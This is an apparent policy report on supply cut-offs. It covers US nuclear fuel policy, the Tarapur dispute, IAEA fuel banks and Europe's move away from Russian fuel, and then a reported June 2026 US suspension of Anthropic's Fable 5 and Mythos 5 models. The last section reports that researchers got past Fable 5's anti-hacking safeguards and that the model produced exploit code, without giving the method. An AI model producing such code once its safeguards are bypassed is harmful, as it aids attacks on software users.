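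The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the bargain into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article specifies no supplier, quantity, price or delivery date. A country that was refused fuel could complain that the refusal broke the spirit of the treaty, but the treaty did not entitle it to any particular shipment. It needed a bilateral agreement for that, such as the one held by India, which never signed the treaty.

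### The United States stops taking orders

The first interruption had little to do with weapons. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American enrichment plants, told customers to sign contracts for at least ten years of fuel, eight years before the first delivery. Customers whose reactors needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described what happened next in a 1975 report.

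European utilities showed little interest as late as March 1974, partly because they expected to buy from two planned European suppliers, Urenco and Eurodif. Orders then surged, because the oil crisis had led governments to expand their nuclear programmes and Urenco looked likely to miss its production targets. By the deadline, the AEC had signed contracts for reactors with a combined capacity of 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Even by stretching its plants' capacity, it could fuel only about 320,000 megawatts, which left it 44,000 short, the equivalent of 44 large reactors. It had already stopped signing contracts on 9 June.

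Until then, the AEC had served American and foreign customers first come, first served, reasoning that favoring some customers would weaken American assurances of dependability. Applied strictly, the rule would have given Japan 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and western Europe one of the 33 it wanted. In August the AEC moved some contracts from Japan to European customers. It granted firm contracts for all 15 outstanding American requests, including one that the queue would have excluded. Of the 78 foreign requests, 33 got firm contracts and 45 got offers that would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as fuel.

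The AEC still signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran during the freeze, because President Nixon had promised them fuel in connection with his Middle East diplomacy. On 6 August, three days before he resigned, Nixon also promised that the United States would supply the holders of conditional contracts "in any event".

The 1974 episode was closer to throttled supply than to a cut-off, since no existing customer was cut off. But foreign utilities learned that when capacity ran short, all American customers would get firm contracts, while foreign customers would depend partly on diplomacy. Nixon's assurance persuaded few of them to wait. Neff and Jacoby found that customers signed 27 conditional contracts and later terminated 25, in some cases because the customer had taken over another buyer's firm contract. The other two, both South Korean, became firm contracts. The American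 order books stayed closed for about five years.

### New conditions on old agreements

India set off a nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974, three weeks before the freeze. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor most likely made it using American heavy water, a liquid that such reactors need to sustain the reaction. In 1970 Washington had warned India in writing not to use American material in any explosive. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had broken no promise.

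Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. After a grace period, a country without nuclear weapons could receive American fuel only if it accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. Earlier agreements had usually required inspection only of what the United States supplied.

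Carter's officials had opposed imposing this condition unilaterally. They worried about countries that had invested in reactors because they trusted American supply, and predicted that these countries would look for other suppliers or build their own plants. Congress kept the condition but let the president waive it. Canada was also tightening its terms, and in 1977 it withheld uranium it had contracted to deliver to Japan and others.

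Neff and Jacoby distinguish such "sovereign" risks from market risks such as strikes and price swings. A contract can specify who pays if prices rise, but they argue that no bilateral contract can deal with a foreign government that abrogates it.

### Tarapur: a thirty-year promise

The Act's hardest test was Tarapur, a power station near Bombay with two American-built reactors. In a 1963 agreement the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the station would need until 1993, which meant it could not put other buyers first. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept inspections of it, and not to reprocess it or pass it on without American consent.

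Shipments slowed after 1975 as American export procedures changed. India applied for about a year's fuel in September 1978 and for the same amount again in August 1979. By then the station was running below capacity to save fuel. India had other nuclear facilities that it refused to open to inspectors, so the outcome of both applications depended on whether the new condition already applied.

The Act applied the condition to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any under which the first export "would occur" after 10 March 1980. India had filed both applications before the September date, but neither shipment had left by the March date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed exports, treated the March date as an absolute deadline and found on 16 May that it could not issue the licences.

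The State Department disagreed. In a legal memorandum printed by the U.S. Senate (1980) with its hearings on Tarapur, it argued that "would occur" referred to when the applicant had reasonably planned to ship, and that the second date existed only to catch applicants who filed early to evade the law. India had planned to ship before March, and the American government had caused the delay. The NRC's lawyers feared that on this reading an application could remain pending for ten years and still escape the condition. Both readings were defensible, but India had built a power station on a thirty-year promise of fuel, and its supply now depended on how American officials interpreted the word "would".

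Carter could authorise the exports under either reading, and in June 1980 he did. Congress then had sixty days of continuous session to overrule him. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told senators that refusal would damage America's reputation as a reliable supplier and give India grounds to consider itself free of its own obligations. India might then reprocess the American fuel it already had, or remove Tarapur from inspection, which no country had done before. The Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, had already offered to supply the fuel instead.

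Opponents thought an exemption would wreck the law at its first test. Senator John Glenn said it would be extremely difficult to refuse any other country afterwards. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, called the more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel "a kind of hostage". He understood India to be saying that the United States must keep supplying fuel or lose its say over that plutonium, and he did not think "blackmail" too strong a word. He added that the American controls would end anyway when the agreement expired in 1993.

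Rowen's complaint shows how much leverage India had despite its dependence on American fuel. The United States feared what India might do with the fuel it had already received, which made cutting off supply risky.

Congress could stop the fuel shipment only if both chambers voted against it. On 18 September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block it. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it go, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Two senators changing sides would have stopped it. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One before the vote.

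### The two legal positions

By April 1981 India had received only the first of the two shipments, and an application for more fuel was pending in Washington. India asked for assurances of uninterrupted supply. According to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), the record of a debate in India's lower house, the Americans replied formally that the agreement made assurances unnecessary but said informally that more fuel would be hard to provide.

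P. V. Narasimha Rao, the foreign minister, argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty because both governments had completed the constitutional steps it required. He said that a law Congress passed in 1978 could not apply to it retroactively, and that American laws were America's concern and India had not agreed to them. He also said that some delays were so long that they almost amounted to default. Another member pressed him on the used fuel, and said it was strange for the United States to abandon the agreement while still claiming rights under it.

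The American negotiators said that existing American law left no hope of further supplies, and they suggested ending the Tarapur agreement by mutual consent. They did not claim that India had broken it. Their position had a sound basis in American law. A later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts and agencies, so officials could not issue a licence that Congress had forbidden.

These positions are broadly compatible. Under the usual rule of international law, a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty, so India could maintain that the United States still owed it the fuel. But that obligation did not secure the export licence that American law required. The 1963 agreement also gave India no practical way to penalise the United States for failing to deliver. India's remedy was to stop honouring its own side of the agreement. It threatened to do so but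 preferred not to while it might still find another supplier.

That supplier was France, which agreed with India and the United States in 1982 to fuel Tarapur for the rest of the agreement's term, with inspections continuing. China supplied fuel in the 1990s and Russia after 2000. The station went on generating electricity, as Narasimha Rao had promised parliament. It still needed American spare parts, and India's urgent request for them prompted *Senate Resolution 198* (1983).

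If the pressure was meant to open India's other facilities to inspectors, it failed. India kept them closed and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States eventually made an exception for India. A new cooperation agreement took effect on 6 December 2008, but American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India almost two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010).

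### How other customers reacted

American officials often blamed the 1974 freeze for creating foreign competitors. The dates support only part of that story.

| Alternative | Decided | Scale | What the 1974 freeze could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet enrichment for western Europe | From 1970 | Deliveries from 1974 to 1990 | Later orders only |
| Urenco (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands) | 1970 | A few hundred thousand units a year by the end of the 1970s | Some of its later growth |
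| Eurodif (France and partners) | 1972 | 10.8 million units a year from 1982 | Firmer commitment to a plan already made |
| Brazil's deal with West Germany | June 1975 | Up to eight reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing | Much of the timing |

A large reactor needs about 100,000 units of enrichment work a year. At that rate, Eurodif's plant in southern France could serve roughly a hundred such reactors, more than twice the number for which the AEC had been unable to promise fuel in 1974.

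Europeans had begun planning their own supply in 1968. Neff and Jacoby trace this mainly to commercial rivalry, because European companies that wanted to sell reactors abroad disliked depending on an American monopoly for the fuel. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology but insisted on protecting its own sales, and the offer seems only to have deepened suspicion. The freeze then made the commercial worry a practical one. In July 1974, answering questions about the American curtailment, a British minister told Parliament that the European Communities had passed a resolution on building enrichment capacity (Hansard 1974). France, which was expanding its reactor programme after the oil crisis, would have needed a very large plant in any case.

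American policy also failed to replace the missing capacity. The government wanted private industry to build the next plant, and a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel planned one of 9 million units a year at a cost of nearly $3 billion, but nobody built it. By about 1979 the United States was taking orders again, but the Department of Energy was losing foreign contracts, according to an NRC document. Four of these contracts were for German and Spanish projects that had themselves been cancelled or delayed, so some of the losses had nothing to do with trust. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, sensibly concludes that the monopoly might have eroded anyway but that American policies hastened its erosion.

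Brazil is the clearest case of a customer that the freeze pushed elsewhere. It had bought its first power reactor from Westinghouse and wanted fuel for two more, but the AEC offered it only conditional contracts. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, together with the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, which the United States had been unwilling to sell. Urenco agreed to supply enriched uranium in the meantime. Brazil had already wanted its own fuel cycle for years before the freeze, which gave a German seller an opening and Brazil's government a good argument at home.

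Only one of the eight reactors promised in the deal had started by 2000, and the German enrichment process never worked commercially. Separately, and outside international inspection, Brazil's navy developed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Urenco also used.

The United States suffered a lasting loss of influence. When it was the only large supplier, a customer it refused had few alternatives, but by the 1980s that customer could turn to France, Urenco or the Soviet Union. Brennan (2025) argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance* that this process is continuing as Russia and China win reactor exports, which leaves American officials with fewer ways to influence other countries' decisions about weapons. But the customers that ended their dependence on American fuel needed years and other governments' help to do so. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most large nuclear countries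 could keep their reactors running for several years after losing their enrichment supply, thanks to stocks and long lead times, whereas a government that loses API access to an AI model has only hours to adjust.

### Whether peaceful help spread the means to make weapons

Atoms for Peace was supposed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also taught people skills that weapons programmes need. India is the clearest example. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities between the 1950s and 1974. The plant that separated the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test used a chemical process that the United States had declassified and presented at a conference in Geneva. Indian scientists did the weapons work, but foreign help had made it quicker and easier.

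The alternatives to American supply also spread nuclear knowledge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in "Spreading Temptation" (2009), compared countries to test whether civilian help made weapons more likely overall, which single cases cannot show. Using civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries that received more peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, so the agreements may partly reflect an intention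 to build weapons rather than create it.

Nicholas Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017), however, found little evidence that countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann also counted research cooperation, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. Miller accepts that a power programme builds technical skill, but argues that it also attracts closer foreign scrutiny and makes sanctions more painful, since a country with reactors to fuel has more to lose if its suppliers stop.

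## Fuel banks and other attempts to guarantee nuclear supply

By 1980, governments that bought nuclear fuel knew that a new law in the supplier's country could stop a delivery they had already contracted for. They asked the IAEA for a supply assurance, an arrangement that provides replacement fuel if a buyer's usual supplier stops deliveries for political reasons. The agency's members took thirty years to agree on one.

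### The committee that could not agree

In June 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply. Its task was to find ways to make nuclear supplies more predictable over the long term without helping anyone build weapons. About fifty states attended, and they agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. One working group drafted principles for nuclear trade. Another designed emergency mechanisms, starting from a model Yugoslavia proposed. In spring 1982 the committee saw "good prospects" for an agreed text on the principles, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982).

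It never agreed on one, and its work ended in 1987. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an international group of experts, says this and similar efforts failed mainly because the parties could not agree on which non-proliferation commitments would entitle a state to take part. Supplier states held "prior consent rights", which let them approve or refuse what a buyer did with material after the sale. Suppliers regarded these rights as their main protection against misuse, but buyers saw them as one more way for a supplier to change the terms later.

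Many countries without nuclear power programmes also rejected any piecemeal deal. They had no reactors that might run short of fuel, so they could hold out for general principles even though this delayed an emergency mechanism. Meanwhile, reactor building slowed across much of the developed world, which removed the urgency.

### The 2005 report

The idea of guaranteeing fuel supply returned after 2003 and 2004, when inspectors were investigating Iran's enrichment programme and Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network came to light. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) describes the debate that followed as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire enrichment technology. The push therefore came less from customers short of fuel than from governments that wanted fewer enrichment plants, as potential recipients noticed.

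Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, appointed the expert group in June 2004. Its members thought the market already largely assured supply. They cited a Finnish power station that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. But they accepted that a state with enrichment plants might cut off supply to another state "to gain leverage" for reasons unrelated to weapons.

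They described progressively broader guarantees against that risk. Enrichment companies could promise to step in for one another. A group of governments could back such a promise by buying guaranteed capacity. The IAEA could also act as guarantor, either by owning a stock of fuel or by calling on supplier states that had agreed in advance to deliver. A "virtual" bank of such commitments would be cheap and would not disturb the market, but its uranium would be held in the countries least trusted by the buyers who were worried about supply.

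A physical bank could store uranium hexafluoride or finished fuel assemblies. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with, keeps for a long time, is easy to transport and can be made into fuel for many types of reactor. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into the core, are made for one reactor's design and operating history. The experts therefore reasonably thought that a stock of assemblies was impractical, but a bank without them would not protect a country that had trouble finding someone to make them.

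The experts also expected a recipient to demand several suppliers, a large enough reserve, near-market prices, and uranium free of other states' consent rights. It would also want quick, non-discriminatory decisions and a neutral judge of whether it was keeping its non-proliferation commitments. In return, they expected the recipient to give up building enrichment or reprocessing plants for at least as long as the supply contract ran.

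Tariq Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, counts about a dozen proposals from governments and others within four years of ElBaradei's first call for a new approach in 2003. They ranged from government promises to joint ownership of plants. The nuclear industry offered explicit guarantees through the IAEA, though it insisted in the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that the market had never yet failed to keep reactors running.

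### How the bank in Kazakhstan works

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to set up its own fuel bank, if others gave $100 million. The United States contributed $49 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to the IAEA. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and the site. The total of about $150 million pays for the bank and at least twenty years of operation.

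The Board approved the bank in December 2010. Talks with Kazakhstan on hosting it took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the agency's demands. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's offer. It is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country, in a building that Kazakhstan leases to the agency for one euro a year. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it.

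The stock is 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says is enough to power a large city for three years. A typical large reactor replaces about a third of its core at each refuelling, and Rauf said the planned stock would supply three such reloads. It may supply fewer for some reactors. The first delivery filled 32 of the 60 cylinders and was enough for one reload, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*, so the full stock would supply closer to two. Even three reloads is small compared with the more than 380 that the market provided each year when Rauf wrote.

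To get fuel from the bank, a state must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to one of its power stations and that it cannot get uranium from the market, another government or any other source. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest annual safeguards report, and its Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning that state.

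The director general decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board voted on the rules but does not vote on each shipment, so decisions are faster and harder to bargain over. However, a supplier with a seat on the Board could try to exploit the last criterion by raising a safeguards issue about a country before cutting it off, which would make the country ineligible.

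If the answer is yes, the state signs a supply agreement and pays before the uranium leaves. The price is the full cost of restocking the bank, so a state that draws on it during a shortage pays the shortage price. Rauf expected the original purchase to cost at least $130 million, including cylinders and transport. At that rate, a third of the stock would cost about $43 million. The state takes ownership at the Ulba plant and has to arrange onward transport and liability cover, and find a factory to turn the hexafluoride into fuel. It may use the uranium only in a power reactor, and needs the agency's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

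The dispute over consent rights came back when the IAEA prepared to buy the uranium. Some supplier states wanted the agency to ask permission before transferring their material to anyone. The agency's staff refused, because a bank that needed a supplier's approval would offer no protection against that supplier, and pointed out that Russia had already given the IAEA authority to transfer uranium from a Russian reserve. But the model supply agreement still subjects the fuel to any conditions the agency needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. In practice, the bank's independence depends on buying uranium that carries few such obligations.

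The bank also depends on Kazakhstan's neighbours. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the usual rail route for its nuclear cargo runs several thousand kilometres through Russia to St Petersburg. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, agreed in 2015 to carry the bank's uranium without interference, and China signed a similar agreement in 2017. The second delivery to the bank was Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched, according to the website Law in Action. If Russia cut off a European country's fuel, the replacement might still have to cross Russia by rail or take a longer route through Shanghai.

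### The Russian, American and British schemes

Three governments set up assurances of their own before the IAEA's bank received any uranium.

| Scheme | In force from | What it offers | Who has to act before fuel moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 2019 | 90 tonnes, owned by the IAEA | The director general; Russia or China for transit |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 2010 | About 120 tonnes, owned by Russia until release | The IAEA, then Russia, which delivers to St Petersburg |
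| American Assured Fuel Supply | 2011 | About 230 tonnes, owned by the American government | The American government, which would also have to license the export |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | 2011 | No stock; a promise not to block enrichment services | The IAEA on eligibility, then the British government |

The American stock, which came from surplus weapons uranium, is the largest and the most dependent on its owner's politics. It would help a country whose Russian or European supplier had failed, but not one in a dispute with Washington, because American officials decide on the release and American law governs the export.

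Russia keeps the uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, but the IAEA decides when to release it, and Russia has agreed in advance to deliver it. A Russian government that refused would be breaking an agreement with an international agency as well as letting down a customer. This gives it a stronger reason to deliver, though it could still refuse.

Britain's scheme deals most directly with the problem India met at Tarapur, where each shipment needed a fresh export licence. Britain promises in advance not to stop enrichment companies from fulfilling their contracts, provided the customer meets non-proliferation conditions. The scheme contains no uranium, and the promise costs almost nothing while the market works. However, it covers only enrichment on British territory, and a future parliament could pass a conflicting law.

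Nobody had asked for fuel from the bank in Kazakhstan by August 2024, according to the plant's operator (*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, The Astana Times, 2024). No public record shows any country using the other three to replace a supply lost for political reasons.

### Why possible recipients were wary

Many governments' main objection to fuel banks was that they could further erode the right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states without nuclear weapons believed that suppliers were already using export restrictions to erode this right. They feared that a country able to buy fuel from an international reserve might soon be told it had no good reason to enrich uranium itself.

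The IAEA has replied that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle plants. The bank's release criteria do not require a recipient to give up enrichment, although the experts of 2005 had thought that such a condition would probably be necessary. This answers the legal objection but not the political one, because some of the bank's supporters hope for the effect that the critics fear. Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, argues that the bank makes it awkward for countries that want their own enrichment to explain why they would bear the expense, according to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*. A country that plans ten reactors could easily justify the expense, because the bank stocks only three reloads.

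Others objected to the conditions. Rauf considers them stricter than any national export controls and than the common guidelines of the main supplier states. India could not use the bank for Tarapur even today, because it keeps its military facilities closed to inspectors. A country whose safeguards record the Board is still examining, as it has examined Iran's, could not use it either. Suppliers are also most likely to cut off these countries. Supporters can reply that donors would not have paid for a reserve without such rules, and that the criteria at least cover only safeguards and supply, so a state cannot be refused over its votes at the United Nations or its tariffs on American cars.

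The size of the stock is harder to defend. The bank could give a country with one reactor two or three years to find another seller. A country with fifteen large reactors, each needing a reload every year, would use up the whole reserve on three of them. If a supplier cut off several countries at once, they would have to compete for the reserve. The bank's defenders answer that a larger reserve would begin to distort the market, and that a cutoff is more likely to affect one country than several.

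They can also argue that a reserve may deter cutoffs without anyone using it, in which case a lack of requests is what we would expect. If the target can run its reactors for another three years, a threat to cut off fuel is much weaker, and the supplier may never make it.

An unnecessary reserve would also go unused. Enrichment was plentiful for most of the period, and the bank's rules bar a state that can still buy elsewhere. Better evidence of deterrence would be a case where a supplier threatened to cut off a customer and then backed down because the customer could turn to the bank, but no such case is public.

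### Replacing Russian fuel after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the nuclear supply system in a way that the designers of the fuel banks had not imagined. Russia had more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. It supplied roughly a quarter of the enrichment that American power companies bought and about 30 per cent of what those in the European Union bought. Ukraine's fifteen power reactors and eighteen in the European Union were VVERs, a Soviet design. Most of those in the European Union relied entirely on Russia for finished fuel assemblies.

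Several countries sold enriched uranium, but fuel assemblies for VVERs, which are Russian-designed reactors, were harder to obtain. VVER assemblies are hexagonal, whereas most Western reactors use square ones, and outside Russia only the American company Westinghouse had recently made them in quantity, at a factory in Sweden. A fuel bank that stored uranium hexafluoride therefore could not help a power station that had no licensed assemblies.

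Ukraine was better prepared than its neighbours because it had started much earlier, loading its first Westinghouse test assemblies in 2005. Engineers found damaged assemblies in 2012, and the regulator suspended use of the fuel until Westinghouse had strengthened the design. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine expanded its orders, and by early 2022 six of its fifteen reactors had used the American fuel. In June 2022 it contracted with Westinghouse to supply all fifteen.

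The two smaller reactors at Rivne, which take a different assembly, still had no Western fuel when the war began. Rivne loaded its first Westinghouse assemblies about eighteen months later, in September 2023, helped by an earlier Westinghouse design that a Finnish power station had used between 2001 and 2007. Bulgaria signed with Westinghouse in December 2022 and loaded the fuel in 2024, with Ukraine's operating experience to show its regulator. A country with no tested design and no neighbour to learn from should expect something closer to Ukraine's first decade than to Rivne's eighteen months.

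Russia stopped gas deliveries to Bulgaria in April 2022 and to Finland in May, after both had refused to pay in roubles, but it kept supplying fuel for their reactors. It probably had several reasons, including Rosatom's interest in its reputation as a builder of power stations abroad. Another likely reason is that a gas customer feels a cut-off within weeks or months, while a reactor that has just refuelled runs for a year or more. Several European operators also built up extra stocks of Russian assemblies while they prepared to switch suppliers. This is better evidence that stocks deter cut-offs than anything in the history of the fuel banks, though these stocks belonged to the customers.

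Formal restrictions followed in May 2024, when the United States passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from that August. The law allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers with no workable alternative, and released about $2.7 billion to expand domestic enrichment. In November 2024 Russia restricted its own exports of enriched uranium to the United States, with exceptions by individual licence. Both governments allowed some trade to continue because new enrichment plants take years to build. American power companies now had to plan around exceptions from two governments, either of which could lapse.

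### What made a promise credible

Fuel the customer already held was the most credible protection, since no later decision abroad could take it away. Ordinary power companies could stockpile it, though this tied up money. The next most credible protection was a second supplier whose fuel the customer had already tested. Ukraine's test assemblies of 2005 brought little immediate benefit and considerable trouble, but they made it possible to switch away from Russian fuel when Ukraine needed to. Neither protection relied on a promise from the original supplier.

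Promises that took the decision to supply fuel away from the supplier before any dispute began had an advantage over those that let the supplier decide on each shipment. The bank in Kazakhstan goes furthest, because the IAEA owns the uranium. Under the Angarsk arrangement and the British assurance, a government consents in advance but still has to honour that consent. The United States keeps both the uranium in the American reserve and the decision to release it, and the reserve's size does not make up for that.

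The conditions for drawing on a reserve also affect its credibility. Recipients can rely more easily on a short list of conditions applied by someone other than the supplier than on a promise to help "responsible" partners. But a list strict enough to satisfy donors excludes many of the countries with the most reason to fear a cutoff. Recipients must also be able to use what the reserve holds. Uranium hexafluoride can't power a reactor until a factory has made it into fuel assemblies. Similarly, a shared reserve of AI chips would be of little use to a state that had lost access to the model it meant to run.

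The IAEA's bank could therefore reassure only the few countries with one or two reactors, a clean safeguards record, a single fuel supplier, and a second company able to make their fuel assemblies.

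## Cut-offs of digital services and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

A customer cut off from a digital service has far less time to adjust than one cut off from nuclear fuel. An office that loses its email stops working the same morning. Two disputes over Microsoft's services in 2025 made other governments notice the difference.

The first concerned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the American government sanctioned him over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, which generally bars American companies from serving him. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever suspending its services to the court but acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The court itself kept its service, and it remains unclear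 whether Microsoft or the court took the final step in disconnecting Khan. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, blocked Nayara's email and messaging because of the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required this, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after stopping it. Microsoft did not deny the interruption and said it was talking to the EU about continuity of service.

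Both disputes began with sanctions on a named person or firm. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft had promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. The order Anthropic received in June 2026 named no foreign customer, and a lawsuit would have been too slow to stop it.

### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court.

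Another dispute was over who had access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post report based largely on unnamed officials, describes a list of 111 organisations that the White House had approved for advanced access. Officials then learned that about 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly revoked its access. Officials say Anthropic took days to identify the extra recipients. A person close to Anthropic denies that it withheld the South Korean company's name.

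On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new frontier models before release. Officials had 60 days to design the process, so it was not yet running when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

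On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls, whose participants included the treasury and commerce secretaries, and argued that officials had misunderstood a limited problem.

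The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and reported on it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction and set out no procedure other than how to apply for a licence.

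"Foreign person" covers people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it included some students in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

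The damage was limited because all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the best of those remaining, kept working in every country. A marketing entrepreneur in Seattle who had been building software with Fable 5 told the Washington Post that losing the model would slow his business down but not stop it. Companies whose systems automatically called the newest model had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to search their software for hidden connections to it.

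### Two accounts of the weakness

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have stopped. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous this was and who refused to cooperate.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated a grave weakness, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic declined because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another called them a last resort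 after hours of "begging", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, describes a narrow finding for which the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor software flaws that were already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling products over such findings would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

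In its later post of 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. But it reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and Amazon and the government, which both had the original report, could easily contradict it if it were false.

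The government has released much less evidence that others can check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the emergency of 12 June is hard to explain on technical grounds alone, but the claim comes from Anthropic's post, not from CAISI.

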